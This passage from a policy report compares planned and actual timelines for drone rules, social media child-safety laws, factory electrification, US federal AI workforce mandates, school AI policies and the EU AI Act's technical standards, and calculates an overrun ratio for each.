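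Waivers also burden applicants, because each must show the FAA how its drones will avoid other aircraft. This is easier for a large delivery company than for a small surveying firm. But flights under waivers gave the FAA evidence it lacked in 2012. Companies delivering packages in north Texas, for example, tested a shared system for keeping their drones apart, and the FAA drew on the results in its proposal.

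### The European Union's rules

European leaders set a looser date, calling in December 2013 for drones to enter civil airspace progressively from 2016. EU aviation law then covered only drones heavier than 150 kg, and each country made its own rules for the rest. Legislators extended EU law to all civil drones in 2018. The European Commission adopted common operating rules in 2019 but postponed their start from July to 31 December 2020 because of the pandemic. The first common rules took effect 84 months after the leaders' call instead of about 24, an overrun ratio of 3.5.

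The EU rules sort flights by risk. Low-risk flights within the pilot's sight need no prior approval, while most flights beyond sight need permission from a national authority, which reviews the operator's risk assessment. Operators were supposed to need only a declaration for some standard types of flight from December 2021, but the Commission postponed this to January 2024, partly because technical standards for the drones were not ready. European operators have had a permanent legal route to flights beyond sight since the end of 2020, but most still need individual approval, much as American operators need waivers.

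## Social media, 2004 to 2026: long delay before the decision, then uneven speed

Drone companies need permission to fly beyond the pilot's sight, so they bear much of the harm when rules are late. Social media companies needed no permission to launch, and they grew for more than a decade while governments relied on voluntary codes. Most of the delay came before any government decided to pass a broad law. Once the government had decided, the law took fifteen months to come into force in Australia and almost seven years in Britain.

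### From first use to a decision

Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and to anyone aged 13 or over in September 2006. Officials saw risks to children early. In July 2006 the US House of Representatives passed a bill requiring federally funded schools and libraries to block social networks, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2008 the psychologist Tanya Byron reviewed children's online safety for the British government and recommended a voluntary code. The European Commission persuaded the main companies to sign a set of safety principles in 2009, and an Australian parliamentary committee reported on the subject in 2011.

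| | First official document on the harm | Decision to pass a broad law | Main duties begin | Share of the wait since 2004 that came before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | March 2008 | May 2018 | March 2025 | 68% |
| European Union | February 2009 | December 2020 | August 2023 | 86% |
| Australia | June 2011 | September 2024 | December 2025 | 94% |
| United States | July 2006 | None | None | Not applicable |

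If the count starts at the first official document instead of Facebook's launch, the shares are 60, 82 and 91 percent.

Some narrower duties came sooner. Since 2015 an Australian regulator has been able to order large social networks to remove material that bullies a child. An EU directive required member states to regulate video-sharing services from September 2020, and Britain applied its version that November. Since May 2026 platforms in the United States have had 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images posted without consent.

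### The UK Online Safety Act

The British government's first plan, a discussion paper published in October 2017, proposed a voluntary code and a levy on companies. In May 2018 the minister in charge, Matt Hancock, complained that only four of the fourteen companies he invited to talks had come. He announced that the government would legislate, promised a detailed plan by the end of the year, and hoped for new laws within a couple of years.

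The plan, published in April 2019, proposed that companies should owe their users a "duty of care", enforced by an independent regulator. The government published a draft bill in May 2021 and introduced a revised one in March 2022, and the Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023. An election, the pandemic and three changes of prime minister contributed to the delay. Ministers also paused the bill in July 2022 during a leadership contest. That November they removed its duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults, because critics feared that companies would delete lawful speech.

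The Act sets out duties in general terms and leaves the details to Ofcom, the communications regulator. On the day the Act passed, Ofcom (2023) published a timetable in three phases, for illegal content, children's safety, and extra duties on the largest services.

| Task and starting point | Assumed lead time | Actual lead time | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed plan, from May 2018 | 7½ months | 10½ months | 1.4 |
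| Act passed, from May 2018 | About 24 months | 65 months | About 2.7 |
| Codes on illegal content and children's safety, from October 2023 | 18 months | 18 months | 1 |
| Illegal-content duties in force, from October 2023 | 14 months | 17 months | 1.2 |
| Register of the largest services, from October 2023 | 14 months | 32 months | 2.3 |

Ofcom finished the children's codes in April 2025, within days of the Act's deadline. A year after the Act passed, Ofcom (2024) had said that new rules would start to take effect in December 2024, but only the duty to assess risks began that month. Companies' duty to protect users from illegal content began on 17 March 2025, and their duty to protect children from harmful content began on 25 July. Ofcom has since opened investigations into nearly 100 services.

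The register was much later because it depended on others. It lists the services that must meet extra duties, such as preventing fraudulent advertising and offering users identity checks. Ofcom could not compile it until the government set the size thresholds, which it did in February 2025, two months after the register was due. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then challenged the thresholds in court. Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* uses the dispute to illustrate how hard it is to decide which services to include. The case ended in August 2025. In November Ofcom postponed the register again, to about July 2026, so that companies could comment on its provisional decisions, according to MLex's *Platforms receive updated timeline for UK's Online Safety Act implementation* (2025). The minister then responsible, whose department had set the thresholds too late for the original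 date, wrote to Ofcom of her "deep disappointment in the delays" (DSIT's *Implementation and enforcement of the Online Safety Act* (2025)).

Ofcom published the register on 10 July 2026. It expects to settle the extra duties by mid-2027, and the companies' first transparency reports are due the same year. Ofcom still cannot use its power to make a company scan for child abuse or terrorist material, because ministers must first approve accuracy standards and someone must then accredit the scanning tools. It has been quicker with work it controls itself. It brought forward its decision on intimate images to May 2026, and in October 2026 it published a report on app stores that was due by January 2027, as Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* records.

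Age checks for pornography took the longest. A 2017 Act required them, and in July of that year the government said they would begin in April 2018. It postponed them twice, the second time because officials had failed to notify the European Commission, and abandoned them in October 2019. The Online Safety Act revived the requirement, and the checks became compulsory on all pornography sites in July 2025. They took 96 months from the July 2017 announcement instead of the planned 9, an overrun ratio of about 11, though the government had abandoned the plan for part of that time.

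### Australia's minimum-age law

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised a minimum age for social media in September 2024. The government introduced its bill on 21 November, and a Senate committee gave the public about a day to comment. Parliament passed the bill on 29 November, according to the medical journal editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026). The law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. It took effect on 10 December 2025, exactly a year after royal assent and on the last day Parliament had allowed, so its overrun ratio was 1.

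Much of the practical preparation had to happen within that year. The law did not specify how platforms should check ages, and the government was still testing the technology in 2025. The regulator, eSafety, issued its formal guidance on 16 September, twelve weeks before the requirement took effect.

Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, and another 300,000 by March 2026 (eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026)). Meta put its own first-year total at 1,536,000 accounts on Facebook and Instagram, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). These totals are a poor measure of how many children left, and surveys are more informative, because one child can hold several accounts and some of the accounts were inactive.

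| Measure | Before the law | One to four months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 10 to 15 with an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children under 16 using a platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children aged 8 to 15 with an account, according to parents | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| Daily use, ages 14 to 15 | 78% | 69% |
| Daily use, over 16 | 80% | 89% |

The first two rows come from the official evaluation, eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026). About a fifth fewer children held accounts, but use fell by only about a twentieth. The parents' survey shows a larger drop, but part of it may only reflect parents knowing less about their children's use. In the official evaluation, the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23 to 33 percent.

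The figures for daily use come from *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of 408 adolescents. More than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. The researchers also compared adolescents just under and just over 16, because an effective law should produce a sudden difference at that age, but they found no clear difference. However, they had chosen their sample size to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Daily use fell by 9 points among those aged 14 and 15 and rose by 9 among those over 16, which suggests the law may have had some effect.

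Most children who kept an account despite the law did so easily. Half of those who kept one told eSafety that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37 percent had listed their age as 16 or above. Some platforms let children repeat the same age check until they passed.

Enforcement has been slower than legislation. In March 2026 eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and aimed to decide on action in at least some cases by mid-year. It was still investigating in July. To win a fine, eSafety must prove in court that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, which means showing what steps were available, what they would cost and how well they would work. In October, *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the government planned to sue the companies.

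Albanese conceded in June that "there are still too many children on social media" and announced a plan to double the maximum fine to A$99 million (AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026)). The High Court could still strike down the law. In November it heard two challenges, from Reddit and a rights group, which argue that the law restricts political communication (ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026)).

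The surveys cover only the first few months, and the government describes the law as a slow cultural change. That view has some support, since the share of children who agreed that most people their age use social media fell from 85 to 74 percent. But although Australia's rule took effect on schedule, many platforms were not yet carrying it out. *Despite Australia's ban, youth still use social media daily*, in Psychiatric News, quotes a commentary by Amrit Kaur Purba that distinguishes legislating a restriction from enforcing it.

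Britain announced in June 2026 that it would also ban under-16s from social media. By August it had not decided which services the ban would cover, but in October, before the ban had begun, Ofcom published advice on checking whether a user is at least 16.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union acted faster than Britain, and its law covers more than Australia's. The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and legislators adopted it in October 2022. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to other services since 17 February 2024, the date set in the law. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to children, and give approved researchers access to data. Every member state had to appoint a regulator with the necessary powers by February 2024, but in May 2025 the Commission took five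 states to court for failing to do so. The Commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, in December 2025, more than two years after the largest platforms' duties began.

### Bills and lawsuits in the United States

Congress has not passed a general law on children's safety on social media. Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022, and the Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it. In June 2026 the House passed its own package by 267 votes to 117, without the duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Several senators called the package "toothless" before a Senate committee advanced a rival version on 5 August (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Civil-liberties groups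 object that the House package goes too far. McKinney (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *The House Passed The KIDS Act*, argues that it is an attempt to control Americans' browsing and private messages.

Lawsuits have moved faster than Congress, even though a 1996 law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Congress wrote it after a court held one service responsible for a user's post because the service moderated its message boards, a ruling that gave companies a reason not to moderate. Courts read the law broadly and for years dismissed most claims about harmful posts.

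Families, school districts and states have therefore sued over product design, such as endless feeds and constant notifications, rather than over users' posts. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Such verdicts can push companies to change their products without a new law, but they come years after the harm.

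### Why governments waited

Immunity laws were one reason for the delay. The EU's law, a 2000 directive, protected a host unless it knew of illegal content and failed to remove it. These laws suited services that only stored what people wrote. Later platforms ranked and recommended posts to each user, and it was unclear whether the immunity covered this. The US Supreme Court heard a case on the question in 2023 but decided it without answering the question.

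Free-speech objections had the most effect in the United States, where judges can strike down a law on those grounds. California passed a children's design code in 2022, and a federal court blocked it before it took effect. In Britain the same objections changed and slowed the bill but did not stop it.

Age checks were also poor. Many services only asked new users to state their age, according to a February 2025 eSafety release carried by Medianet (2025). Better methods, such as checking an identity document or estimating age from a photograph, had existed for some time, but they cost money, raised privacy concerns and made mistakes. Companies had little reason to improve their checks until a law required it.

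The companies also lobbied heavily. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, estimated in 2021 that digital firms spent more than €97 million a year on influencing EU institutions. It is hard to say how much this delayed regulation, since the EU adopted the Digital Services Act within 22 months while the firms were spending at that rate.

The last reason was doubt about the harm itself. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health. Most of the studies are also correlational, so they cannot show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more.

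### Whether waiting was right

A government that acts on such evidence does definite harm for an uncertain benefit. Age checks burden adults as well as children, and a ban cuts some teenagers off from friends and support they can't find elsewhere. An early law may also address the wrong danger. The House bill of 2006 was meant to protect children from strangers, while today's main concern is feeds that recommend harmful material and are hard to stop watching. Early laws can also last a long time. Congress wrote Section 230 before social media existed, and thirty years later it still affects what courts can do. On this view, governments were right to wait until they knew what they were regulating.

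Their critics reply that the platforms had become entrenched by then, as the Collingridge dilemma predicts. When Australia acted, 96 percent of its children aged 10 to 15 used social media, according to a study the government had commissioned. The platforms had to find and close millions of existing accounts, which is harder than refusing to open new ones, and they could afford to fight the law in court.

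Waiting also did little to make the evidence conclusive. The companies held the most useful data and had no general duty to share it. Once nearly every teenager was online, researchers had few offline teenagers to compare them with. The Digital Services Act now gives researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms. The British government may create a similar scheme but does not have to, and had not done so by July 2026.

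Governments had good reason to wait before imposing a ban, since the evidence of harm was thin in 2008 and is still disputed. They had much less reason to delay measures that would have produced evidence or made later rules workable. They could have required data access, tested age checks and made companies report how many under-age users they found without deciding whether social media was harmful. Australia would then have had more than one year to get its age checks working.

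## Training people, from factory electricity to government AI staff

Australia's minimum-age law took effect on schedule, although many platforms could not yet check ages properly. Rules can also take effect before enough people know how to apply them. American factories first used electric motors in the 1880s but did not get half of their power from them until about 1919, partly because few engineers knew how to design a plant around them. Publishing a list of the AI skills that agencies need does not itself train staff, but even that took the US government's personnel office 30 months instead of 18.

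### Why training takes longer than a rule

A regulation can bind every company in a country at once, but each worker has to learn a job individually. Before that training can start, an employer has to work out how the new technology changes the job, someone has to write a course, and instructors have to learn to teach it. The FAA, for example, had no standard drone procedures to teach its air traffic controllers.

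Suppose an agency needs 5,000 inspectors for a new technology. It spends six months defining the job, a year writing the course and six months preparing 20 instructors, who can each teach 25 people twice a year. The first class starts after two years, and 1,000 inspectors then qualify every year, so the agency has all 5,000 after seven years. But this assumes that nobody leaves. If a tenth of the inspectors leave each year, then

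inspectors next year = 0.9 × inspectors this year + 1,000

and the total passes 5,000 only in the seventh year of teaching, nine years after the start. If a fifth leave each year, the total approaches 5,000 but never reaches it.

An agency can save time by hiring people who already have the skills, as the Aeronautics Branch did in 1927 when it appointed practising physicians to examine pilots. But there may be few such people when a technology is new, and other employers want them too.

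### Factory electrification

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford University, made factory electrification the standard example of a slow transition. His 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer" used it to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, and a factory probably first ran machinery on electricity in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983).

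| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving US factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | About 11% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | About 78% |

Productivity grew slowly for most of this time. According to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929.

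The layout of the factories explains much of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long steel shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, even if the work called for a different arrangement. All the shafts turned whenever the engine ran, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

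At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The switch could save fuel, but energy made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs. Later, some owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft.

The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved straight through the plant. This mattered because moving materials accounted for more than a fifth of the average factory's wage bill. Buildings no longer had to support heavy shafts, so they could be lighter and have a single storey. Workers could also alter one department without stopping the others.

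David attributed the delay mainly to the money owners would have lost by scrapping plants that still worked. Electricity was also expensive until regional power companies cut their prices during the 1910s. David's account also included skills. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes him as writing that companies had to work out the details in many kinds of plant and many places, "thereby building up a cadre of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers". These people learned by designing electric factories, so their number could grow only as fast as companies built such factories.

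Electricity supplied half of all factory power about 36 years after its first use, and 78 percent after about 46 years. Electrification has no overrun ratio because no one was in charge of it or had promised to finish it by a certain date.

### What later economists dispute

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, dispute that factories were slow to learn. They used census figures for large urban counties from 1890 to 1940 to compare industries that needed a lot of power with those that needed little. They checked whether the gap between them grew faster in counties within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant, where electricity was cheap. By 1900, productivity in the industries that needed a lot of power was already growing faster in those counties. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, these industries had also invested in more equipment and changed the mix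 of workers they employed. On this evidence, electrification was slow nationally because most factories lacked cheap power, and factories that had it reorganised quickly.

In *Gains from Factory Electrification*, Damron (2025) studied individual factories in North Carolina and also found obstacles other than skill. The share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. Factories were more likely to electrify if they were within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant or owned by a corporation, probably because corporations could raise money more easily than partnerships. Water-powered factories were slower to switch than steam-powered ones.

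It is also uncertain how much electricity contributed to the boom of the 1920s. David and Wright themselves attribute part of the boom to the end of mass immigration, which raised wages and led employers to keep and train better workers. Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared the United States with Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general rise in productivity as electricity spread. In 108 British industries in the early 1930s, the link between electricity use and output per worker was moderate at best.

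Economists disagree about which skills electric factories required. Damron found that the best-paid workers gained most, which suggests that skill became more valuable. Fiszbein and colleagues found that the share of unskilled workers rose while the share of craftsmen fell. Gray (2013), in *Taking technology to task*, found that demand rose for clerical, planning and people skills and fell for jobs that required dexterity. A school training workers for electric factories in 1900 could easily have taught the wrong skills.

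These studies weaken David's account as evidence that people take decades to learn a new technology. Where power was cheap, factories substantially changed how they worked in about ten years. AI may spread faster still, since most offices already have the computers and connections it needs. But employers still have to reorganise the work, as factory owners did.

### The AI in Government Act

The AI in Government Act became law on 27 December 2020. According to the U.S. Code's *Update of Occupational Series for Artificial Intelligence*, it gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for US federal agencies, 18 months to identify the main skills needed for AI work and create or update an official job category for it. By the same deadline, in late June 2022, OPM also had to estimate how many AI employees each agency had and forecast the number two and five years ahead.

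| Task, counted from December 2020 | Time allowed | Time taken | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list of AI skills | 18 months | 30 months | 1.7 |
| Estimate and forecast of AI staff | 18 months | 35 to 41 months | About 2 |
| Job category for AI work | 18 months | Unfinished after 40 months | At least 2.2 |

OPM published the first list in July 2023. In February 2024 it was still working on the skills requirement, with a new memo and a survey, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024).

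GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) reported that OPM had neither created nor updated a job category. By May 2024, OPM had finished the estimate and the forecast but still had not done either. A few weeks earlier, it had issued guidance on classifying AI jobs in Hinton (2024), *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance*, but GAO kept its recommendation open.

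OPM told the auditors that it had not created the category because a single one would not suit AI work in government, and that it preferred guidance covering several kinds of job. This is sensible, because a tax examiner and a weather scientist may both use AI and have little else in common. But the law also allowed OPM to update an existing category, and OPM's objection does not explain why the list of skills was a year late. The work required no new technology and no agreement from outside companies.

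Agencies were choosing and running AI systems before OPM had officially described the skills this required. For fiscal year 2022, 20 of the 23 agencies that GAO examined reported about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, about 200 of which were already in operation.

### Departures from the federal workforce

Three successive administrations have made the use of AI in government a priority, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. But in 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to cut staff and restrict hiring. Nearly 378,000 people left 22 major agencies that year and about 127,000 joined, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). The agencies' combined workforce fell by more than 11 percent between December 2024 and January 2026. The Department of Education lost more than 45 percent of its employees, while the Department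 of Homeland Security lost about 1 percent.

These figures cover all employees, so they do not show whether agencies lost or gained AI specialists. But the cuts also reached the people who plan and organise training. OPM lost more than a third of its staff, according to HR Dive. In February 2023 GAO had advised it to draw up a plan for closing skills gaps among its employees. OPM officials later told GAO that they had not done so because they were prioritising other workforce changes. In November 2025 OPM's inspector general reported that the cuts had created immediate gaps in what the office could do.

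Auditors also found gaps in how the federal tax agency planned for AI staff, according to *GAO Report Reveals Gaps in IRS AI Workforce Planning, Inventory Management* (Collins, March 2026).

OPM began a programme in March 2026 to recruit people at the start of their careers into government. New recruits can restore staff numbers fairly quickly, but they can't replace the experience of the people who left. An official who left after ten years knew things about the agency's systems and past decisions that no course covers.

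### Teachers and students

New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices on 3 January 2023, less than five weeks after OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. Working Educators calls this the clearest case of a ban later reversed. The Los Angeles school district also banned ChatGPT and then allowed it again. It later launched and shut down its own chatbot, according to Tech Policy Press' *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle with Classroom AI Policy*.

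In September 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared, both districts announced new limits. New York paused the use of generative AI for a year from pre-kindergarten to eighth grade, which affects about 600,000 students, and restricted older students to specific uses. Los Angeles suspended its use on school devices for all students for the 2026–27 school year, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). Klein's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) reports that both policies grew out of parents' concerns about technology in schools, and that such bans are very hard to enforce because companies are building AI into so many of the products schools already use.

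Teacher training has taken longer than the bans. RAND, a US research organisation, found in *More Districts Are Training Teachers on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that 23 percent of school districts had given teachers some training on AI by autumn 2023, and 48 percent by autumn 2024. If districts kept to their plans, nearly three-quarters would have done so by autumn 2025. In 2024 the share was 67 percent among districts with few poor students and 39 percent among those with many. A district counts even if it held only one session, so these figures overstate how many teachers can use AI well. In January 2026, Prothero and Shen (2026) described schools as still beginning to offer such training.

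Supporters of the new limits want time to study how AI affects children before its use becomes routine. New York officials gave this as a reason for the one-year pause. Working Educators argues that broad bans don't last, and that a district proposing one should explain publicly why it expects its own to last. The pause is easier to defend if schools use the year to prepare teachers. News From The States reports that New York will require high school students to complete a 45-minute lesson on AI twice a year.

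### Whether AI shortens training

If AI can teach people faster, past training times may be a poor guide to future ones. The best workplace evidence is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company. An AI tool suggested replies while the agents chatted with customers. Agents with two months' experience performed as well with the tool as agents with more than six months' experience did without it. Agents who used the tool also seem to have learned from its suggestions, because they kept some of their advantage during outages.

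Results for students depend on how the AI works. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues compared an AI tutor with ordinary classes for 194 physics students at Harvard. The typical student learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in 49 minutes instead of 60. But the researchers had designed the tutor carefully for just two lessons, and they tested the students soon afterwards.

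Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave high school students in Turkey a chatbot for practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than students without one, but scored 17 percent lower in an exam taken without help. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

These experiments measured how quickly people learned material that others had already mastered. The customer-support tool was trained on conversations of the company's best agents, and physicists knew how to teach the Harvard lessons. An agency training its first inspectors of advanced AI systems has few experts to learn from and no established course. AI could shorten the teaching, but the agency would still have to decide what its inspectors should do.

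## The EU AI Act, 2021 to 2028: a law that arrived before its standards

In 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, which set detailed duties for AI used in fields such as hiring, lending and policing. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, and the EU relied on outside experts to finish the standards that inspectors would need to check AI systems against. No standard had taken legal effect by then. A few days before the deadline, legislators postponed the duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The main parts of the law that did not need new standards began on time.

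### Planned and actual dates

The European Commission set up an expert group on AI in June 2018, published a discussion paper in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, 39 months after the proposal, and entered into force on 1 August.

The act sorts AI systems by how much harm they can do. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk systems, the next tier down, include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*. Their makers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, let people oversee the system, and make it accurate and secure. Makers of most other AI have few duties or none.

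| Duties | Start date in the 2024 law | Actual or new start date | Overrun ratio, from August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | February 2025 | 1 |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2025 | 1 |
| General enforcement and most transparency rules | August 2026 | August 2026 | 1 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 | 1.2 |
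| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 | 1.7 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 1.3 |

The last two ratios assume that the new dates hold. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026. But a regulator may take years to act on a duty after it starts to apply, as happened with the Digital Services Act.

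### How the law relies on standards

The AI Act states what a high-risk system must achieve and leaves the technical details to *harmonised standards*. These are European standards that the Commission has requested, checked and listed in the Official Journal. Authorities must presume that a company following a listed standard complies with the parts of the law it covers. The EU has written product laws this way since 1985. The process has six steps:

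1. The Commission sends a request to the standards bodies.
2. A committee of experts writes a draft.
3. The public comments on the draft through national standards institutes, in a stage called the enquiry.
4. The committee deals with the comments, and the institutes normally hold a formal vote.
5. The standards bodies publish the standard, and the Commission checks that it covers what the law requires.
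6. The Commission lists the standard in the Official Journal.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not specify how to measure it. A listed standard can supply a method, and a company that uses it can be more confident that it complies. Without one, the company can still comply, but this costs more and is riskier because it has to choose its own method and defend it to a regulator who may disagree.

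The European Commission cannot simply write the standards itself. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that standards writing was a private activity based on consensus and that it had no power to interfere with the technical content. Its seven officials on the AI committee are observers. Legislators had therefore set companies a binding deadline that depended on work no EU institution controlled. The Commission can adopt substitutes called common specifications when standards are missing, but these were late too.

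### Three target dates

The European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its counterpart for electrical technology (CENELEC) are responsible for writing the standards. They set up a joint AI committee in June 2021, two months after the European Commission proposed the law. By December 2022 the Commission had drafted its request for the standards, the *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2022). It sent the final request on 22 May 2023, covering ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

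| Date set | Set by | Standards due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission | 30 April 2025 | Missed |
| June 2025 | Commission | 31 August 2025 | Missed |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC | End of 2026 | One listed by late October 2026 |

The standards bodies reported "significant delays" in September 2024. In April 2025 they said the work would probably finish in 2026 (Kroet, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, 2025). In June the Commission nevertheless set a new deadline in August, only ten weeks away (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request*, 2025). It gave the bodies two months to update their work plan, which left about a week between the updated plan and the deadline for the finished standards. The August deadline is therefore poor evidence of what anyone expected. The first deadline is better evidence, because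 the bodies accepted it and had almost two years to meet it.

The first standard to take effect was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Commission listed it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The plan allowed 23 months from the request, and the standard took 41:

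overrun ratio = 41 ÷ 23 ≈ 1.8

The 2025 deadline was for drafting the standards, which the Commission checks afterward. If the count stops when the standards bodies adopted EN 18286, it took 38 months and the ratio is about 1.6.

For the whole set of standards, 1.8 is a minimum. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, describes the other standards as still under development. The German standards institute, DIN (2026), was collecting comments on the draft risk management standard until 11 November. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité also lists the standards for logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as unfinished.

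The first standard, EN 18286, may also have been one of the easier ones. It covers how a company organises its work, such as its documentation and its control over a system from design to retirement. Although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that it "changes everything", the standard does not explain how to test whether a system is accurate or secure.

### Why the standards were late

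The experts began work on the standards before the act had been adopted. In its request of May 2023, *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission über einen Normungsauftrag an das Europäische Komitee für Normung* (2023), the European Commission acknowledged that Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the act and warned that the deadlines might need to change. The final text appeared in July 2024, less than ten months before the standards were due, and the experts had to bring their drafts into line with it.

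The subject was also new, and the Commission called the work "technically complex and novel" when it replaced the request. Product standards usually deal with physical dangers that engineers have long known how to measure, such as a machine that can crush a hand. The AI standards must also protect fundamental rights. Whether hiring software treats applicants fairly is partly a legal and moral question, and people who understand the software may know little about discrimination law.

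Existing international standards were of limited use. The Commission allowed the committee to build on them only where they fitted the purpose of the act. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024) reported that in 2024 the committee declined to develop two key standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC, because of what it called the specific European context. Joint standards might have been ready sooner, but might have failed the Commission's check.

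The committee was also large. CEN and CENELEC say it has drawn the widest participation ever in European AI standards, from companies, universities, trade unions and consumer groups. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the committee published advice on running meetings with many experts and a paper on coping with stress from heavy workloads. The newsletter appeared in April, the month the standards were due, and forecast that drafts would reach public comment only over the summer.

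In autumn 2025 the two bodies took emergency measures. They postponed other new AI standards to free experts for the overdue ones, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) records. They also asked a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and allowed publication without a formal vote if the enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) acknowledges that when the committee skips the vote, it deals with the public's comments only in the next version. Companies may then build their systems to a standard with known faults and have to adapt them later.

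Having fewer people do the work faster also strengthens an older complaint, that a few large companies dominate the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory made this complaint to the Ombudsman and asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A month earlier, the Commission had proposed making the whole European standards system faster and giving smaller companies a larger part in it (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). Speed and wider participation can conflict, because the committee has to answer the comments that each additional group brings.

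### National authorities and outside assessors

From 2 August 2025, the Act required each member state to have one authority to supervise AI systems on the market and another to approve the private firms that assess some of those systems. Governments could assign many of these duties to existing regulators, but they still had to choose the regulators and give them legal powers.

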